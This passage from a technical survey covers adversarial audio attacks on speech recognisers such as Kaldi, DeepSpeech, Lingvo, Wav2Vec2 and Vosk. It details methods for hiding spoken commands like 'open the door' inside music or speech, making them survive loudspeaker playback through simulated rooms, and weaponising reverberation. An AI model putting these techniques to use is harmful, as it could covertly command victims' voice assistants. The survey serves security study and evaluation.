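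Twenty-two non-native English speakers transcribed original and altered recordings over headphones in a soundproofed room. Their error rate was 12.59% on the originals and 12.61% on the altered versions. Nobody picked out the hidden sentence, even when the perturbation played alone.

That test measured whether people understood the words. In a second test, 27 listeners, after exclusions, rated how good the altered clips sounded next to the originals. The versions made with the hearing model scored significantly better than those made without it, but listeners normally still preferred the original. The altered versions often scored close to the original for only one of the nine clips of speech, music and birds, a clip of birdsong. People could usually tell that something had changed when they compared the clips directly, but a victim would not have the original to compare.

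SNR would have been a poor substitute for these tests. On Kaldi, it fell from 21.8 dB at λ = 20 to 19.4 dB at λ = 0, even though the perturbation at λ = 0 stayed closer to the threshold. Szurley and Kolter found a sharper conflict between SNR and sound quality on DeepSpeech, where adding a masking penalty lowered the SNR from 27.9 to 24.1 dB but raised a computed speech-quality score from 3.3 to 4.0, out of a maximum of 4.5. Both versions made DeepSpeech transcribe all 100 recordings as "open the door".

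Schönherr and colleagues assumed full access to the model and fed it audio files directly. MP3 compression garbled the hidden sentence but did not restore the original transcript. *Imperio* (2019) later extended the Kaldi attack to audio played through a loudspeaker, while *Imperceptible, Robust, and Targeted Adversarial Examples for Automatic Speech Recognition* (2019) attacked another recogniser, Lingvo, in simulated rooms.

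### Commands inside songs

The other attack of 2018 used no hearing model and relied on music for cover. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *CommanderSong*, had a speech synthesiser say a command, ran it through Kaldi, and noted the most likely state in each frame. They then altered a song until the network produced the same sequence. For the first sound of "echo", for example, the sequence is state 6383 followed by seven frames of state 5760. Because a recogniser needs only three or four frames to identify a sound, where people typically need six or more, they could also drop repeated frames and alter a shorter stretch of the song. (Their printed objective subtracts one state number from another, which makes little sense for arbitrary labels. The program presumably worked on the scores behind them.)

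Yuan and colleagues used 26 songs and 12 commands to make more than 200 files, and Kaldi recognised every word of every command. The signal-to-noise ratio was between 14 and 18.6 dB. They convert this to a perturbation of less than 4%, which they conclude should be too slight to notice. However, that figure refers to energy, and 4% of the energy is a fifth of the amplitude. In their survey of 204 people, the share who reported something abnormal ranged from 15% for soft music to 28% for rock, but nobody recognised any word of a command.

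They added random noise during the optimisation so that the attack would work through loudspeakers. At 1.5 metres, Kaldi then recognised between 60% and 96% of the command words, depending on the loudspeaker and the command. These perturbations were almost as strong as the music, with an SNR below 2 dB, and about 65% of listeners noticed something odd. Many blamed the loudspeaker, and again nobody made out a command.

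### The same network in a Vosk download

Yuan and colleagues attacked the ASpIRE Chain Model, a public model released on 15 October 2016. Kaldi's *ASpIRE Chain Model* (2016) describes the training data as Fisher English, a collection of telephone conversations, with added noise and room impulse responses. Training on noisy, reverberant speech therefore did not protect the model from an attacker who had its parameters.

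Alpha Cephei describes vosk-model-en-us-aspire-0.2, one of its Vosk models, as the "Kaldi original ASPIRE model, not very accurate". It is therefore a repackaging of the Kaldi release that CommanderSong attacked, though the match may not be complete. Kaldi's page lists two types of network under the ASpIRE name, and a remark in Shmyrev's *Kaldi models testing* (2020) indicates that Vosk's package uses Alpha Cephei's own large language model. If so, the G in its HCLG graph is different, and the same acoustic scores could lead to different words. It would be easy to play the published CommanderSong demos to this Vosk model, but nobody seems to have reported doing so.

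The finding also covers only an old model, the ASpIRE package. Alpha Cephei (2021) trained a new English model that had an error rate of 6.27% on clean LibriSpeech, compared with 11.72% for ASpIRE. The company has since moved ASpIRE to a list of older models.

### Vosk's old and new models

A classic Vosk model is a Kaldi chain model with a time-delay neural network, in which each layer combines information from several neighbouring frames. Besides MFCCs, the network receives an i-vector, a short list of numbers that summarises the speaker's voice and the recording channel. The GigaSpeech version adds recurrent layers, and its large graph needs 16 gigabytes of memory. Shmyrev notes that this version no longer outputs "the" during long silences, as the previous model did.

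The Georgian models of May 2026 belong to this Kaldi line, which Alpha Cephei now calls "old Vosk". When it released models for Kazakh and Kyrgyz, the company said it maintains the line because developers can update the language model quickly. The newer Russian models have a different design. Alpha Cephei's *Zipformer2 model trained with k2-fsa/icefall on Russian data* describes a model built with a current end-to-end toolkit instead of Kaldi, and *Nickolay V. Shmyrev*, the developer's Hugging Face profile page, lists another streaming Russian model from May 2026.

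That month Vosk's developer also published noise results for version 0.62 of the Russian models. In *In-depth evaluation of ASR engines*, Shmyrev fed 1,000 noise samples to each recogniser and measured how many words it produced, ideally none. The main model's score fell from 99.03 in version 0.54 to 29.59, and the small streaming model's fell from 48.38 to 40.04. A competing Russian recogniser, T-one, scored 14.10. The main model's accuracy on speech hardly changed, so a model can evidently learn to stay silent during noise without getting much better at recognising speech through it. Its average WER fell from 9.74% to 9.53%, but rose from 6.2% to 6.5% on far-field recordings, which are made at a distance from the microphone.

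Larger models are not always more accurate either. In T-Tech's *T-one*, Vosk 0.54, with 65 million parameters, had an error rate of 11.28% on Russian call-centre recordings, while Whisper large-v3, with 1.54 billion, had 19.39%. None of these figures come from tests with adversarial perturbations.

### How far the Kaldi results carry over

No published experiment appears to attack a Vosk model directly, so the argument that Vosk is vulnerable depends on its relation to Kaldi. There is a strong case that the method would work on the classic Vosk models, because their parameters are public, the networks are differentiable, and Kaldi supplies the alignment tool. The i-vector complicates the attack because it depends on the audio and so changes with the perturbation, but an attacker could hold it fixed while optimising and check the result afterwards. Schönherr and colleagues measured their success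 rates on a model with simpler features, trained on 80 hours of newspaper sentences, so their results give little evidence of the rate on a model trained on podcasts.

A file made for one model is much less likely to work on another. Yuan and colleagues fed several of their songs to DeepSpeech, and none produced the command. The songs worked better on the commercial Chinese service iFLYTEK, where "open the door" and "good night" always worked but "airplane mode on" failed completely in one of two products. Those were the loud versions made for playback. *A Modularized Approach to Study the Security of Automatic Speech Recognition Systems*, a survey by Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2021), shares several authors with CommanderSong. Based on their own transfer experiments, Chen and colleagues argue that attacks usually fail to transfer because the target phrase is only weakly present in the audio.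 They reject the view of Abdullah and colleagues that the cause lies in speech recognition itself. If Chen and colleagues are right, perturbations kept near the hearing threshold should transfer worst.

Attacks that only aim to corrupt the transcript transfer more easily between systems. *Audio Adversarial Examples: Attacks Using Vocal Masks* (2021) tested the same masking sounds on five recognisers. The faintest mask raised Kaldi's WER from 32% to 48% and DeepSpeech's from 13% to 35%, while human listeners' WER rose only from 7% to 10%. The loudest mask raised Kaldi's WER to 90%, but it also raised the listeners' to 77%.

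The Kaldi experiments show little about the newer Russian models beyond the fact that an attacker can use the gradients of a network whose parameters are public. The older design has one practical advantage, which is that most of the small classic models let a developer change the vocabulary while the program runs. A recogniser restricted to "lights on" and "lights off" cannot output "unlock front door", though an attacker could still try to turn one permitted command into the other.

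## Attacks played through a loudspeaker in a room

Most of the attacks on DeepSpeech and Kaldi gave the recogniser a sound file. A home voice assistant listens through a microphone, so an attacker has to play the sound near it. None of the perturbations that Carlini and Wagner computed for DeepSpeech in 2018 worked when played through the air. Other researchers have since made targeted attacks work this way, but much less reliably than with files, and often with a perturbation that people can plainly hear.

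### Why playback ruins a digital perturbation

A small shift in timing can disrupt an attack. In *Towards Resistant Audio Adversarial Examples*, Dörr, Markert and colleagues (2020) added up to 800 samples of silence (a twentieth of a second) to the start of finished attacks on DeepSpeech. This alone moved the transcript up to 30 character edits away from the target. DeepSpeech starts a new frame every 320 samples, so a delay of 320 or 640 samples keeps the same samples grouped together, while any other delay makes the frames divide the perturbation in different places. Shifting an unaltered recording also changes its features, but by less.

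In a room, the attacker cannot control this delay. Sound travels at about 340 metres per second, so at 16,000 samples per second, moving the loudspeaker by 2.1 centimetres shifts the recording by one sample. The attacker also does not know exactly when the recogniser starts listening. Dörr and colleagues therefore shifted the audio at random during the optimisation. At each step they split 320 samples of silence randomly between the start and end of the recording, then discarded the part of the gradient that belonged to the silence. In playback tests this brought the transcripts closer to the target, even though the optimisation did not simulate echoes.

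Echoes weaken the attack more than a delay does because they mix frames together. Each frame that reaches the microphone also contains parts of the perturbation from many earlier frames. The attacker computed those parts to produce other characters, so they interfere with the character intended for the current frame.

The equipment changes the sound too. A small loudspeaker reproduces some frequencies strongly and others hardly at all, so an attack that relies on the weak frequencies loses part of its perturbation. Turning up the volume helps only to a point. Szurley and Kolter found that error rates rose when the signal was so strong that the microphone cut off its peaks. They simulated rooms when computing their attack but tested playback only in an anechoic chamber, whose walls absorb nearly all echoes.

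### Averaging over many rooms

The standard remedy is to look for a perturbation that works on average across many rooms, since the attacker does not know which one it will have to survive. This is called expectation over transformation. *Imperio* credits the idea to work on images, in which researchers 3D-printed a turtle that a classifier took for a rifle from almost every angle. For sound, the transformation is convolution with a room impulse response *h*, and the attacker solves

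$$\min_\delta \; \mathbb{E}_{h \sim \mathcal{H}}\big[L(h * (x+\delta),\, t)\big] \;\approx\; \min_\delta \; \frac{1}{K}\sum_{j=1}^{K} L(h_j * (x+\delta),\, t) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|\delta\| \le \varepsilon$$

Here $\mathcal{H}$ is the range of rooms the attacker considers likely, *t* is the target sentence and the asterisk stands for convolution. The attacker can't compute the exact average, so they draw *K* impulse responses and average the loss over those. A perturbation that works only because of the particular echoes in one room has a high loss in the others, so the optimisation moves away from it.

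Convolution is easy to differentiate. If *r* is the sound at the microphone, the gradient for sample *m* of the played audio is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial x_m} = \sum_n h_{n-m} \, \frac{\partial L}{\partial r_n}$$

Each sample affects the recording whenever one of its echoes arrives, and the formula adds up those effects, weighted by the strength of each echo. Attackers can treat the room as one more layer in front of the network. They can add background noise, random delays and filters for the equipment in the same way.

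### Building a room from mirrored sound sources

Some attackers use impulse responses that acousticians recorded in real rooms. Most simulate them, because a simulator can generate as many as they want. *Pyroomacoustics* (Scheibler, Bezzam and Dokmanić, 2017) describes a widely used package based on the image source method, which treats each wall as a mirror for sound. An echo reaches the microphone as if it came directly from a second loudspeaker at the mirrored position behind the wall. The simulator replaces the walls with these mirrored sources, then mirrors them again for sound that bounces more than once.

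Each source *s* contributes one click to the impulse response. If $d_s$ is its distance from the microphone and $g_s$ the number of reflections, then

$$h_n = \sum_s \frac{(1-\alpha)^{g_s}}{4\pi d_s} \; \tilde\delta\!\left(n - F \frac{d_s}{c}\right)$$

The factor α accounts for the sound the walls absorb at each bounce, and dividing by $d_s$ accounts for the sound weakening with distance. *F* is the number of samples per second, *c* is the speed of sound, and $\tilde\delta$ is a click, slightly smoothed because the delay is rarely a whole number of samples.

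If a loudspeaker and a microphone are 2 metres apart and each is 1 metre from the same wall, the mirrored loudspeaker is 1 metre behind the wall and 2.83 metres from the microphone. Direct sound arrives after 94 samples and the echo after 133. If α is 0.3, the echo is about half as strong as the direct sound. A box-shaped room has six mirrored loudspeakers for single reflections and 18 more for double reflections. Including all paths with up to ten reflections brings the total to 1,560 mirrored loudspeakers.

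The method assumes that the walls absorb all frequencies equally and that the reflecting surfaces are large compared with the wavelength. A 100 Hz tone has a wavelength of 3.4 metres, longer than most furniture. The 2017 version also assumed that loudspeakers emit sound, and microphones pick it up, equally in all directions, which real ones do not. Scheibler and colleagues called adding directional patterns critical for closing the gap between simulation and experiment.

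### DeepSpeech at half a metre

Yakura and Sakuma (2018), in *Robust Audio Adversarial Example for a Physical Attack*, were the first to make a targeted attack on DeepSpeech work over the air. They restricted the perturbation to frequencies between 1,000 and 4,000 Hz, averaged the loss over samples from 615 recorded impulse responses, and added random noise. The carriers were four-second clips of a Bach cello suite and a pop song by Owl City, and the targets were "hello world", "open the door" and "ok google". They played each file ten times in a meeting room, with the microphone about half a metre from the loudspeaker, and ten more times over FM radio.

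For all six pairs of clip and phrase, they found a file that worked every time by both routes. The SNR of these files ranged from 13.4 dB for "open the door" in the pop song down to 0.2 dB for "ok google" in the Bach, where the perturbation was about as strong as the music. When they accepted files that worked in at least half of the plays, the range was 4.2 to 14.6 dB. CommanderSong's files for playback against Kaldi were all below 2 dB.

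The perfect scores partly reflect how Yakura and Sakuma chose the files. For each pair, they played 500 intermediate versions ten times each, which took more than 18 hours, and reported the faintest one with a perfect record. A file with a true success rate of 90% has about a one in eight chance of succeeding 20 times in a row, so choosing from hundreds favours files that succeeded partly by luck. An attacker choosing files this way would need access to the room or one much like it.

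They also tried leaving out parts of the method, with "hello world" as the target. No attack worked without the frequency filter. The attack still worked without the impulse responses, using only the filter and the noise, but the SNR fell from 9.3 to −4.2 dB for the Bach and from 11.8 to −3.8 dB for the pop song. The perturbation was then louder than the music, with roughly five or six times the amplitude it had when the impulse responses were included. In this experiment, training on echoes mainly made the attack quieter.

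In a listening test with 25 people per file, between 32% and 56% noticed something abnormal, but nobody made out the target phrase. Given eight phrases to choose from, at most two of the 25 picked the right one for any file. Listeners seemed to blame the sound quality, with comments such as "It was like hearing over a bad Skype connection". Distortion is easier to hide in music because few people know exactly how a given clip should sound.

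### Lingvo: echoes first, masking afterwards

Hiding a whole sentence in speech is harder than hiding two or three words in music. *Imperceptible, Robust, and Targeted Adversarial Examples for Automatic Speech Recognition*, by Yao Qin and colleagues, attempted the harder task in 2019 against an encoder-decoder model built with Google's Lingvo toolkit. They worked in stages because optimising for everything at once proved difficult. They first lowered the limit on the perturbation for as long as it still produced the target sentence in one random room. They then raised the limit a little and required success in a whole set of random rooms. Finally, they pushed the perturbation towards the masking threshold of the speech.

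The masking threshold was calculated once, from the clean recording. A room filters the speech and the perturbation in the same way, so a perturbation that the speech masks in the file should stay roughly masked in the room. This holds only if most of the room's impulse response fits into one analysis window and both sounds come from the same loudspeaker.

Qin and colleagues drew 1,000 simulated rooms for computing the attack and 100 others for testing it, and used 100 LibriSpeech recordings.

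| Audio in the simulated test rooms | Exact sentence | Word error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Clean speech, against the real transcript | 31% | 15.4% |
| Attack trained on rooms, against the target | 63% | 14.5% |
| The same with a higher limit on the perturbation | 65% | 13.8% |
| Attack trained on rooms, then masked | 50% | 23.0% |

Attacks computed without simulating rooms had a 0% success rate. When rooms were included, Lingvo transcribed the attacker's sentence perfectly about twice as often as it perfectly transcribed the real sentence from clean speech. The version with masking worked for only 81% of the recordings. For the rest, adding masking made the attack fail in a set of eight random training rooms.

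Masking was also much less effective at hiding the noise than it had been in the digital version. In that version, which did not have to survive echoes, 23% of listeners heard noise, against 19% for clean speech. In the version built to survive echoes, 83% heard noise even after masking, against 6% for clean speech in that round of the test. The rooms were all simulated, and Qin and colleagues wrote that their examples did not yet work fully over the air.

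### Kaldi in real rooms

In *Imperio*, Schönherr's group extended its Kaldi attack to real rooms. The optimisation switched to a new simulated box-shaped room every ten steps, for up to 2,000 rooms. The simulated rooms were 2 to 15 metres long and wide, with a reverberation time (RT60) between zero and one second and random loudspeaker and microphone positions. For each condition, the group made 20 files, played each one five times, and counted the files that were transcribed as the target sentence with no wrong words. The group excluded files whose peaks exceeded the format's range, because they could not be played.

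The first tests took place in a laboratory with adjustable walls, with the loudspeaker 3 metres from the microphone. In reverberant conditions, the attack came much closer to the target transcription when it took more of the simulated echo into account. With a reverberation time (RT60) of 0.65 seconds, the word error rate (WER) against the target was 91.6% when the simulation covered the first 512 samples of the impulse response, and 68.7% when it covered 8,192, or about half a second. The longer simulation took four times as long to compute, more than five hours for ten seconds of audio, and needed a louder perturbation, with a segmental SNR of 3.2 dB instead of 7.6 dB.

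To test whether knowing the room helps an attacker, *Imperio* compared the generic attack with a version that drew its simulated rooms from a narrow range around the real laboratory. The generic attack had the lower WER with speech as the carrier, 42.2% against 65.0%, and also with music and birdsong. *Imperio* concludes that knowing the room is unnecessary and that the generic attack is more likely to succeed. The generic attack did come closer to the target on average, but the count of perfect files does not support the claim that it succeeds more often, since each version produced six out of 60 across the three carriers.

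The group then tested the generic attack in three ordinary rooms. To block the direct path, they put the loudspeaker under a table in the lecture and meeting rooms, and outside the open door of the office.

| Room | Floor area | RT60 | In line of sight: WER | Perfect files | Path blocked: WER | Perfect files |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lecture room | 77 m² | 0.80 s | 40.0% | 2 of 20 | 71.3% | 0 of 20 |
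| Meeting room | 38 m² | 0.74 s | 55.3% | 1 of 20 | 62.0% | 0 of 20 |
| Office | 31 m² | 0.64 s | 74.0% | 1 of 20 | 82.7% | 1 of 20 |

The perfect result from outside the office door is striking, but it comes from one file. The most reverberant room gave the best results, even though longer reverberation made the attack worse in the laboratory. Distance does not explain this, because the loudspeaker was closer in the meeting room (1.9 metres) than in the lecture room (2.9 metres). RT60 evidently misses something about a room that affects the attack, such as how strong the direct sound is relative to the echoes.

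Hiding the perturbation also made the attack much less effective here. With hearing thresholds, the WER in the laboratory at its shortest RT60 rose from 33.3% to 69.6%, although two of 20 files were perfect in both versions.

### SpeechBrain: good in simulation, poor in an office

*An Integrated Algorithm for Robust and Imperceptible Audio Adversarial Examples* (Ettenhofer, Schulze and Pizzi, 2023) reports the widest gap between simulated and real results. The attack targeted a SpeechBrain encoder-decoder model trained on LibriSpeech. It handled echoes and masking in a single loss, whereas Qin and colleagues had used stages. At every step, a small neural network generated eight new impulse responses, and the attack added noise and a random delay to each of the resulting copies of the audio.

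In simulation this worked well for short targets. Averaged over 50 recordings, the attack with both echoes and masking had a WER of 2.9% for "please open the door" and 55.0% for the longest of four target sentences. The version without masking produced "please open the door" exactly in 86% of simulated trials. Ettenhofer and colleagues then played each file ten times in a small, quiet office, half a metre from the microphone. None of these plays produced the target sentence. The average WER was 94.8% for the version without masking and 97.4% for the one with it. (One table labels these figures as results for other attacks, but the text and a second table support this reading.) At 3 metres, the version without masking had a WER of 99.0%, hardly better than an attack that ignores room effects.

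Using only "please open the door", they next changed the range of RT60 from which the simulator drew its rooms. The original range, 0.2 to 0.8 seconds, had given a WER of 95.0%. Drawing from 0.2 to 0.5 seconds lowered it to 81.4%, and drawing from 0.4 to 0.5 seconds lowered it to 74.8%. Only the 0.4 to 0.5 second range produced the exact target, in 8.40% of plays. Two of its 50 files worked every time and account for almost half of the successes.

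Ettenhofer and colleagues infer that the office had an RT60 between 0.4 and 0.5 seconds. They never measured it, so their evidence that the simulation matched the room is that the attack worked. A narrower range may also be easier to optimise for. The range from 0.2 to 0.3 seconds excludes the office's estimated RT60, but its WER of 86.7% was still better than that of the full range, which includes it. The range from 0.4 to 0.8 seconds also includes it, and gave 95.0%. Matching the room probably helps, since the best range did better than equally narrow neighbouring ranges, but it may not explain the whole improvement. In *Imperio*, by contrast, adapting the attack to the room raised the WER. The two experiments used different models, rooms and equipment, and nobody has resolved the disagreement.

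An attack can easily overfit to its simulated rooms. When the attack reused a fixed pool of 32 impulse responses instead of generating new ones, exact success in new simulated rooms fell from 86% to 18%. With a pool of 128, it was 46%. Pools from one room and pools from many rooms gave similar results, so the positions of the loudspeaker and microphone seem to matter more than the room's dimensions.

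Ettenhofer and colleagues suggest that the failure in the office may be due to the loudspeaker and microphone, whose effect on the sound they had not simulated. That fits Yakura and Sakuma's finding that nothing worked without a frequency filter. But it cannot be the whole explanation, because *Imperio* did not simulate the equipment separately either, and some of its files still worked.

### Wav2Vec2 and 700 simulated rooms

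In March 2026, Alexey Protopopov tested these ingredients separately in *Over-the-air White-box Attack on the Wav2Vec Speech Recognition Neural Network*. The attack on Wav2Vec2 combined four steps:

1. A penalty, with weight λ, on any part of the perturbation above the masking threshold.
2. A filter for the loudspeaker and another for the microphone, both passing 50 to 8,000 Hz.
3. Convolution with simulated rooms.
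4. Random silence before and after the audio.

Protopopov used Pyroomacoustics to simulate more than 700 variants of one furnished room, changing the positions of the walls, loudspeaker and microphone. A block represented a sofa, and a cloth-covered wall represented a curtain. Most earlier attacks sampled a few rooms at each optimisation step, but Protopopov ran the audio through all the variants at every step and summed the losses. λ started at zero and increased by a fixed amount each time Wav2Vec2 transcribed the audio as the target sentence in every simulated room.

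For the real test, Protopopov played the attack through a JBL Go 3 portable speaker and recorded it with the built-in microphone of a ThinkPad laptop. One file was played ten times for each condition.

| Steps included | λ = 0: exact successes | λ = 0: WER against target | λ = 0.15: exact successes | λ = 0.15: WER against target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0% | 0.44 | 40% | 0.09 |
| No equipment filter | 0% | 0.45 | 20% | 0.20 |
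| No room simulation | 0% | 0.86 | 0% | 0.87 |
| No random time shifts | 0% | 0.83 | 10% | 0.24 |

Room simulation matters most. Without it, the transcript had almost nothing in common with the target, however long the optimisation ran. When the attack combined room simulation with all the other components, Wav2Vec2 correctly produced about 90% of the words in the attacker's sentence on average.

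The smaller differences are less certain. A 40% success rate means four plays out of ten, which is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 12% to 74%. The difference between two successes and four could easily be chance. Repeating one file also doesn't show how much files differ, and they differed greatly in Ettenhofer and colleagues' office. Protopopov does not report the target sentence, the distance or the SNR, so the 40% is hard to compare with other results.

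The filter may have had little effect because it removes so little. Wav2Vec2 takes 16,000 samples per second, and such a recording contains nothing above 8,000 Hz, so the filter only cuts frequencies below 50 Hz. Yakura and Sakuma's filter let through a far narrower range. The simulated rooms already supply some time shifts, because sound takes longer to reach a microphone that is further away. Dörr and colleagues saw the same effect in the Lingvo files. Those computed mainly to withstand echoes also withstood added silence fairly well.

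Protopopov was surprised that raising the weight on masking made the attack more effective as well as quieter. The table suggests a simpler explanation than masking itself, which is that longer optimisation may have helped. The version with λ = 0 stopped the first time it succeeded in all the rooms, after one hour, while the version with λ = 0.15 had to succeed in all of them again after each increase in λ and ran for 11.5 hours. In *Imperio*, where both versions had the same maximum number of steps, masking made the attack less accurate.

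Protopopov planned to continue until λ reached 1 but stopped early because the number of steps grew exponentially with λ, and 10,000 steps took more than two days. The perturbation was still audible as noise in the recording.

### What simulated success is worth

In *Room for Error*, Cullen, Marchant and colleagues (2026) argue that research on these attacks has ignored too much of the acoustics, including the positions of the people and devices in the room. They built a fast simulator and ran more than 8 million trials on Whisper and wav2vec. Taking the acoustics into account raised the word error rate by up to 94.5% in relative terms, which would raise a rate of 20% to about 39%. This result measures errors in the transcript, not success in making the system output a chosen sentence.

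They also replace the usual single SNR with two, one for how detectable the attack is at its source and one for its effect at the victim's microphone. A single SNR works for a file, where the ratio of speech to perturbation is fixed, but not when the two come from different places. If the attacker's loudspeaker is 1 metre from a bystander and 4 metres from the victim's microphone, the perturbation is 12 dB weaker at the microphone than at the bystander's ear, ignoring echoes. If the victim is speaking close to the microphone, the speech is also much stronger there. The bystander could therefore hear an obvious noise while the SNR at the microphone suggested a faint one. Most of the SNRs in this section were calculated from the file alone, or in *Imperio*'s case from the file after convolution with one measured impulse response, so they do not show who in the room would notice the attack.

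Two of the experiments above measured success both in simulation and in reality. For the same target phrase, the success rate of Ettenhofer and colleagues' attack fell from 86% in simulation to zero in reality. Protopopov's procedure required the final file to succeed in all 700 simulated rooms, but the file worked in four real plays out of ten. Simulated rooms are nearly indispensable for computing such attacks, but success rates measured in them predict real-world success poorly. Running more simulated trials reduces the role of chance but does not correct the simulator's own errors. Cullen and colleagues did include real-world tests alongside their 8 million simulated trials.

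Ettenhofer and colleagues cite *Metamorph*, a 2020 attack on DeepSpeech that reportedly worked at up to 6 metres, even without a line of sight. It used measured impulse responses, with extra training to remove traces of the recording equipment. Liu and colleagues found that short sounds played before the speech still worked in real rooms and vehicles once they had been trained for robustness.

Average success rates can also understate the danger, because an attacker can choose the files that work best. *Imperio* recommends computing a batch of files and keeping the most robust ones. In Ettenhofer and colleagues' office, an attacker who had tested all 50 files beforehand could have kept the two that never failed. It is unknown whether those two would also have worked in another office.

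## Reverberation as the distortion

Echoes were an obstacle for the attacks in the last section because they blurred perturbations that had worked when the audio was supplied as a file. But echoes also cause recognition errors by themselves, and people are used to hearing them. An attacker can therefore use echoes as the distortion, since a recording that sounds as if it was made in a bare room arouses little suspicion. Judging such an attack requires knowing how many errors an ordinary room causes.

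### How one sound covers the next

When a sound stops, its reverberation fades by 60*t*/RT60 decibels in *t* seconds. The level it fades from depends on the direct-to-reverberant ratio (DRR), which compares the energy that reaches the microphone in a straight line with the energy that arrives by way of the walls. For an impulse response *h*,

$$\text{DRR} = 10 \log_{10} \frac{\sum_{n \in \text{direct}} h_n^2}{\sum_{n \notin \text{direct}} h_n^2}$$

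Suppose a speaker holds a vowel, and a consonant 20 dB weaker follows a tenth of a second after the vowel ends. If the DRR is 0 dB and RT60 is 0.6 seconds, the vowel's reverberation starts out about as loud as the vowel and has faded by only 10 dB when the consonant arrives, so it is still 10 dB louder than the consonant. The two would be equally loud if RT60 were 0.3 seconds, or if the microphone were 63 centimetres from the speaker instead of 2 metres. Moving the microphone that much closer raises the DRR by 10 dB, because the direct sound gets stronger while the reverberation stays about the same throughout the room.

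The recogniser's logarithmic features exaggerate the effect. Echo that fills the brief silence before a "t" or "k" can change the features there by tens of decibels, but barely affects those of the loud vowel next to it. The echo also has the pitch and timbre of the speaker's voice, so it is probably harder to separate from the speech than a steady hiss.

Goswami (2026), in *RIR-Mega-Speech*, listened to eight of the worst cases from a test of Whisper's small model on reverberant audiobook sentences. The errors included "zit" for "sit", "bad" for "bat", and missing short words such as "the" and "to". In both substitutions, a voiced consonant replaced its unvoiced counterpart, as one might expect if the sound of a neighbouring vowel ran into the consonant. Eight recordings are too few to establish a pattern, and two of them had reference transcripts with disfluencies or partial words that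 are hard to recognise even in clean audio.

Reverberation makes speech harder for people to understand too, at least when there is also noise. In *Effects of reverberation on speech intelligibility in noise for hearing-impaired listeners*, listeners with normal hearing heard speech 4.4 dB below the level of the noise. Lengthening the reverberation of the speech from 0.15 to 0.5 seconds lowered their intelligibility scores by 14 points, on a scale close to percentage points, and lengthening it to 1.5 seconds lowered them by 33. Scores for listeners with impaired hearing fell by about as much.

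### What an ordinary room costs Whisper

For *RIR-Mega-Speech*, Goswami convolved LibriSpeech sentences with about 5,000 simulated room impulse responses. The main test ran Whisper small on 1,500 sentences twice, once clean and once with a randomly chosen impulse response applied. The WER rose from 5.20% to 7.70%, with a 95% interval for the increase of 2.06 to 2.98 percentage points. The interval is narrow because each sentence serves as its own control, so differences in difficulty between sentences do not widen it.

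The average increase of 2.50 points mainly describes fairly dry rooms, because half the recordings in the whole collection have an RT60 of 0.36 seconds or less. WER was about 6% where RT60 was between 0.2 and 0.4 seconds, and about 10% where it was between 1.0 and 1.2 seconds. WER fell as the DRR rose, and above 10 dB it was close to the clean-speech level. The 25 worst recordings all had a WER above 50%, and most combined an RT60 above 0.8 seconds with a DRR below −5 dB.

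*Whisper-RIR-Mega* (Goswami, 2026) compared five sizes of Whisper on 1,600 LibriSpeech sentences, each paired with one reverberant version that had no added noise. The table gives the reported WER and the character error rate (CER), which is calculated the same way but on characters instead of words.

| Whisper model | WER, clean | WER, echo | Increase (points) | CER, clean | CER, echo | Increase (points) |
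|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| tiny | 54.88% | 70.38% | 15.50 | 3.72% | 7.52% | 3.80 |
| base | 46.50% | 57.94% | 11.44 | 3.08% | 4.88% | 1.80 |
| small | 35.88% | 43.31% | 7.44 | 2.05% | 3.04% | 0.99 |
| medium | 30.06% | 36.00% | 5.94 | 1.90% | 2.38% | 0.48 |
| large-v3 | 29.00% | 31.31% | 2.31 | 3.07% | 4.51% | 1.44 |

The WER columns probably show the share of sentences with at least one error; they can hardly be word error rates. Whisper small has 35.88% here on clean audiobooks but 5.20% in *RIR-Mega-Speech*, which also used LibriSpeech. All ten figures are also multiples of 1/1,600, to the precision given. Counting sentences would produce this pattern, but averaging error rates over sentences of different lengths almost never would. If the columns do count sentences, reverberation increased the number with errors by 248 for the tiny model and 37 for large-v3.

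Goswami concludes that larger models lose less accuracy to reverberation. The counts of sentences with errors support this, but the character error rates support it only up to the medium model. Large-v3 made errors in fewer sentences than medium but got more characters wrong, both with and without reverberation, so a few of its transcripts must have been very wrong. Invented or repeated text would have this effect, but the benchmark includes no analysis of individual transcripts.

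*Whisper-RIR-Mega* describes its impulse responses as real and measured, but they come from a collection that Goswami (2025), in *RIR-Mega*, describes as entirely simulated, using box-shaped rooms and the image source method. Using simulated responses may matter less here than it does for attacks, whose success in simulated rooms is a poor predictor of success in real ones. Saini, Bezzam and colleagues (2026), in *FFASR*, tested 15 leading recognisers with impulse responses measured in one office and with simulated copies of them. The average WER was 29.0% with the measured responses and 27.7% with the simulated ones. However, most of these researchers work for the company that makes the simulator, and the simulator models sound waves in more detail than the image source method does.

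Real rooms also contain noise, and echo and noise together cause far more errors than echo alone. On 500 of the *RIR-Mega-Speech* recordings, Whisper small's WER rose from 8.00% to 30.95% after Goswami added white noise 10 to 15 dB below the speech. Saini and colleagues' main test also combined echo and noise, using newly recorded sentences in 14 simulated furnished rooms. The 15 systems averaged a WER of 4.4% on close, echo-free speech. In the rooms, they averaged 10.1% when the speech was at least 14 dB above the noise, 20.5% at 8 to 12 dB, and 41.3% at 6 dB or less. At 6 dB or less, Whisper base reached 117% and tiny 137%, mostly because they inserted repeated phrases or made-up sentences.

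### AdvReverb: optimising the echo

Reverberation causes recognition errors, and *AdvReverb* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2023) aims to let an attacker choose them. Most earlier attacks compute a faint sound δ and add it to the speech *x*, so the recogniser receives *x* + δ. AdvReverb instead computes an impulse response *r*′ and convolves the speech with it, so the recogniser receives *x* ∗ *r*′. The perturbation consists entirely of delayed and filtered speech.

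Convolving a sound with an impulse response multiplies the sound's spectrum by that of the response. This can strengthen or weaken frequencies already in the sound but cannot add new ones. With a single response for the whole sentence, the same filter would have to push each sound towards a different target. Chen and colleagues therefore cut the recording at the boundaries between phonemes, grouping short ones together, and gave each segment its own response. Neighbouring segments overlap by a hundredth of a second and fade into each other, because abrupt joins would click.

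Each response starts as a copy of *r*, an impulse response measured in a real room. The attack then adjusts the copies by gradient descent to solve

$$\min_{r'_1, \ldots, r'_K} \; L(x', t) + \alpha \Big( \|x * r - x'\|_2 + \frac{1}{K} \sum_{k=1}^{K} \|r - r'_k\|_2 \Big)$$

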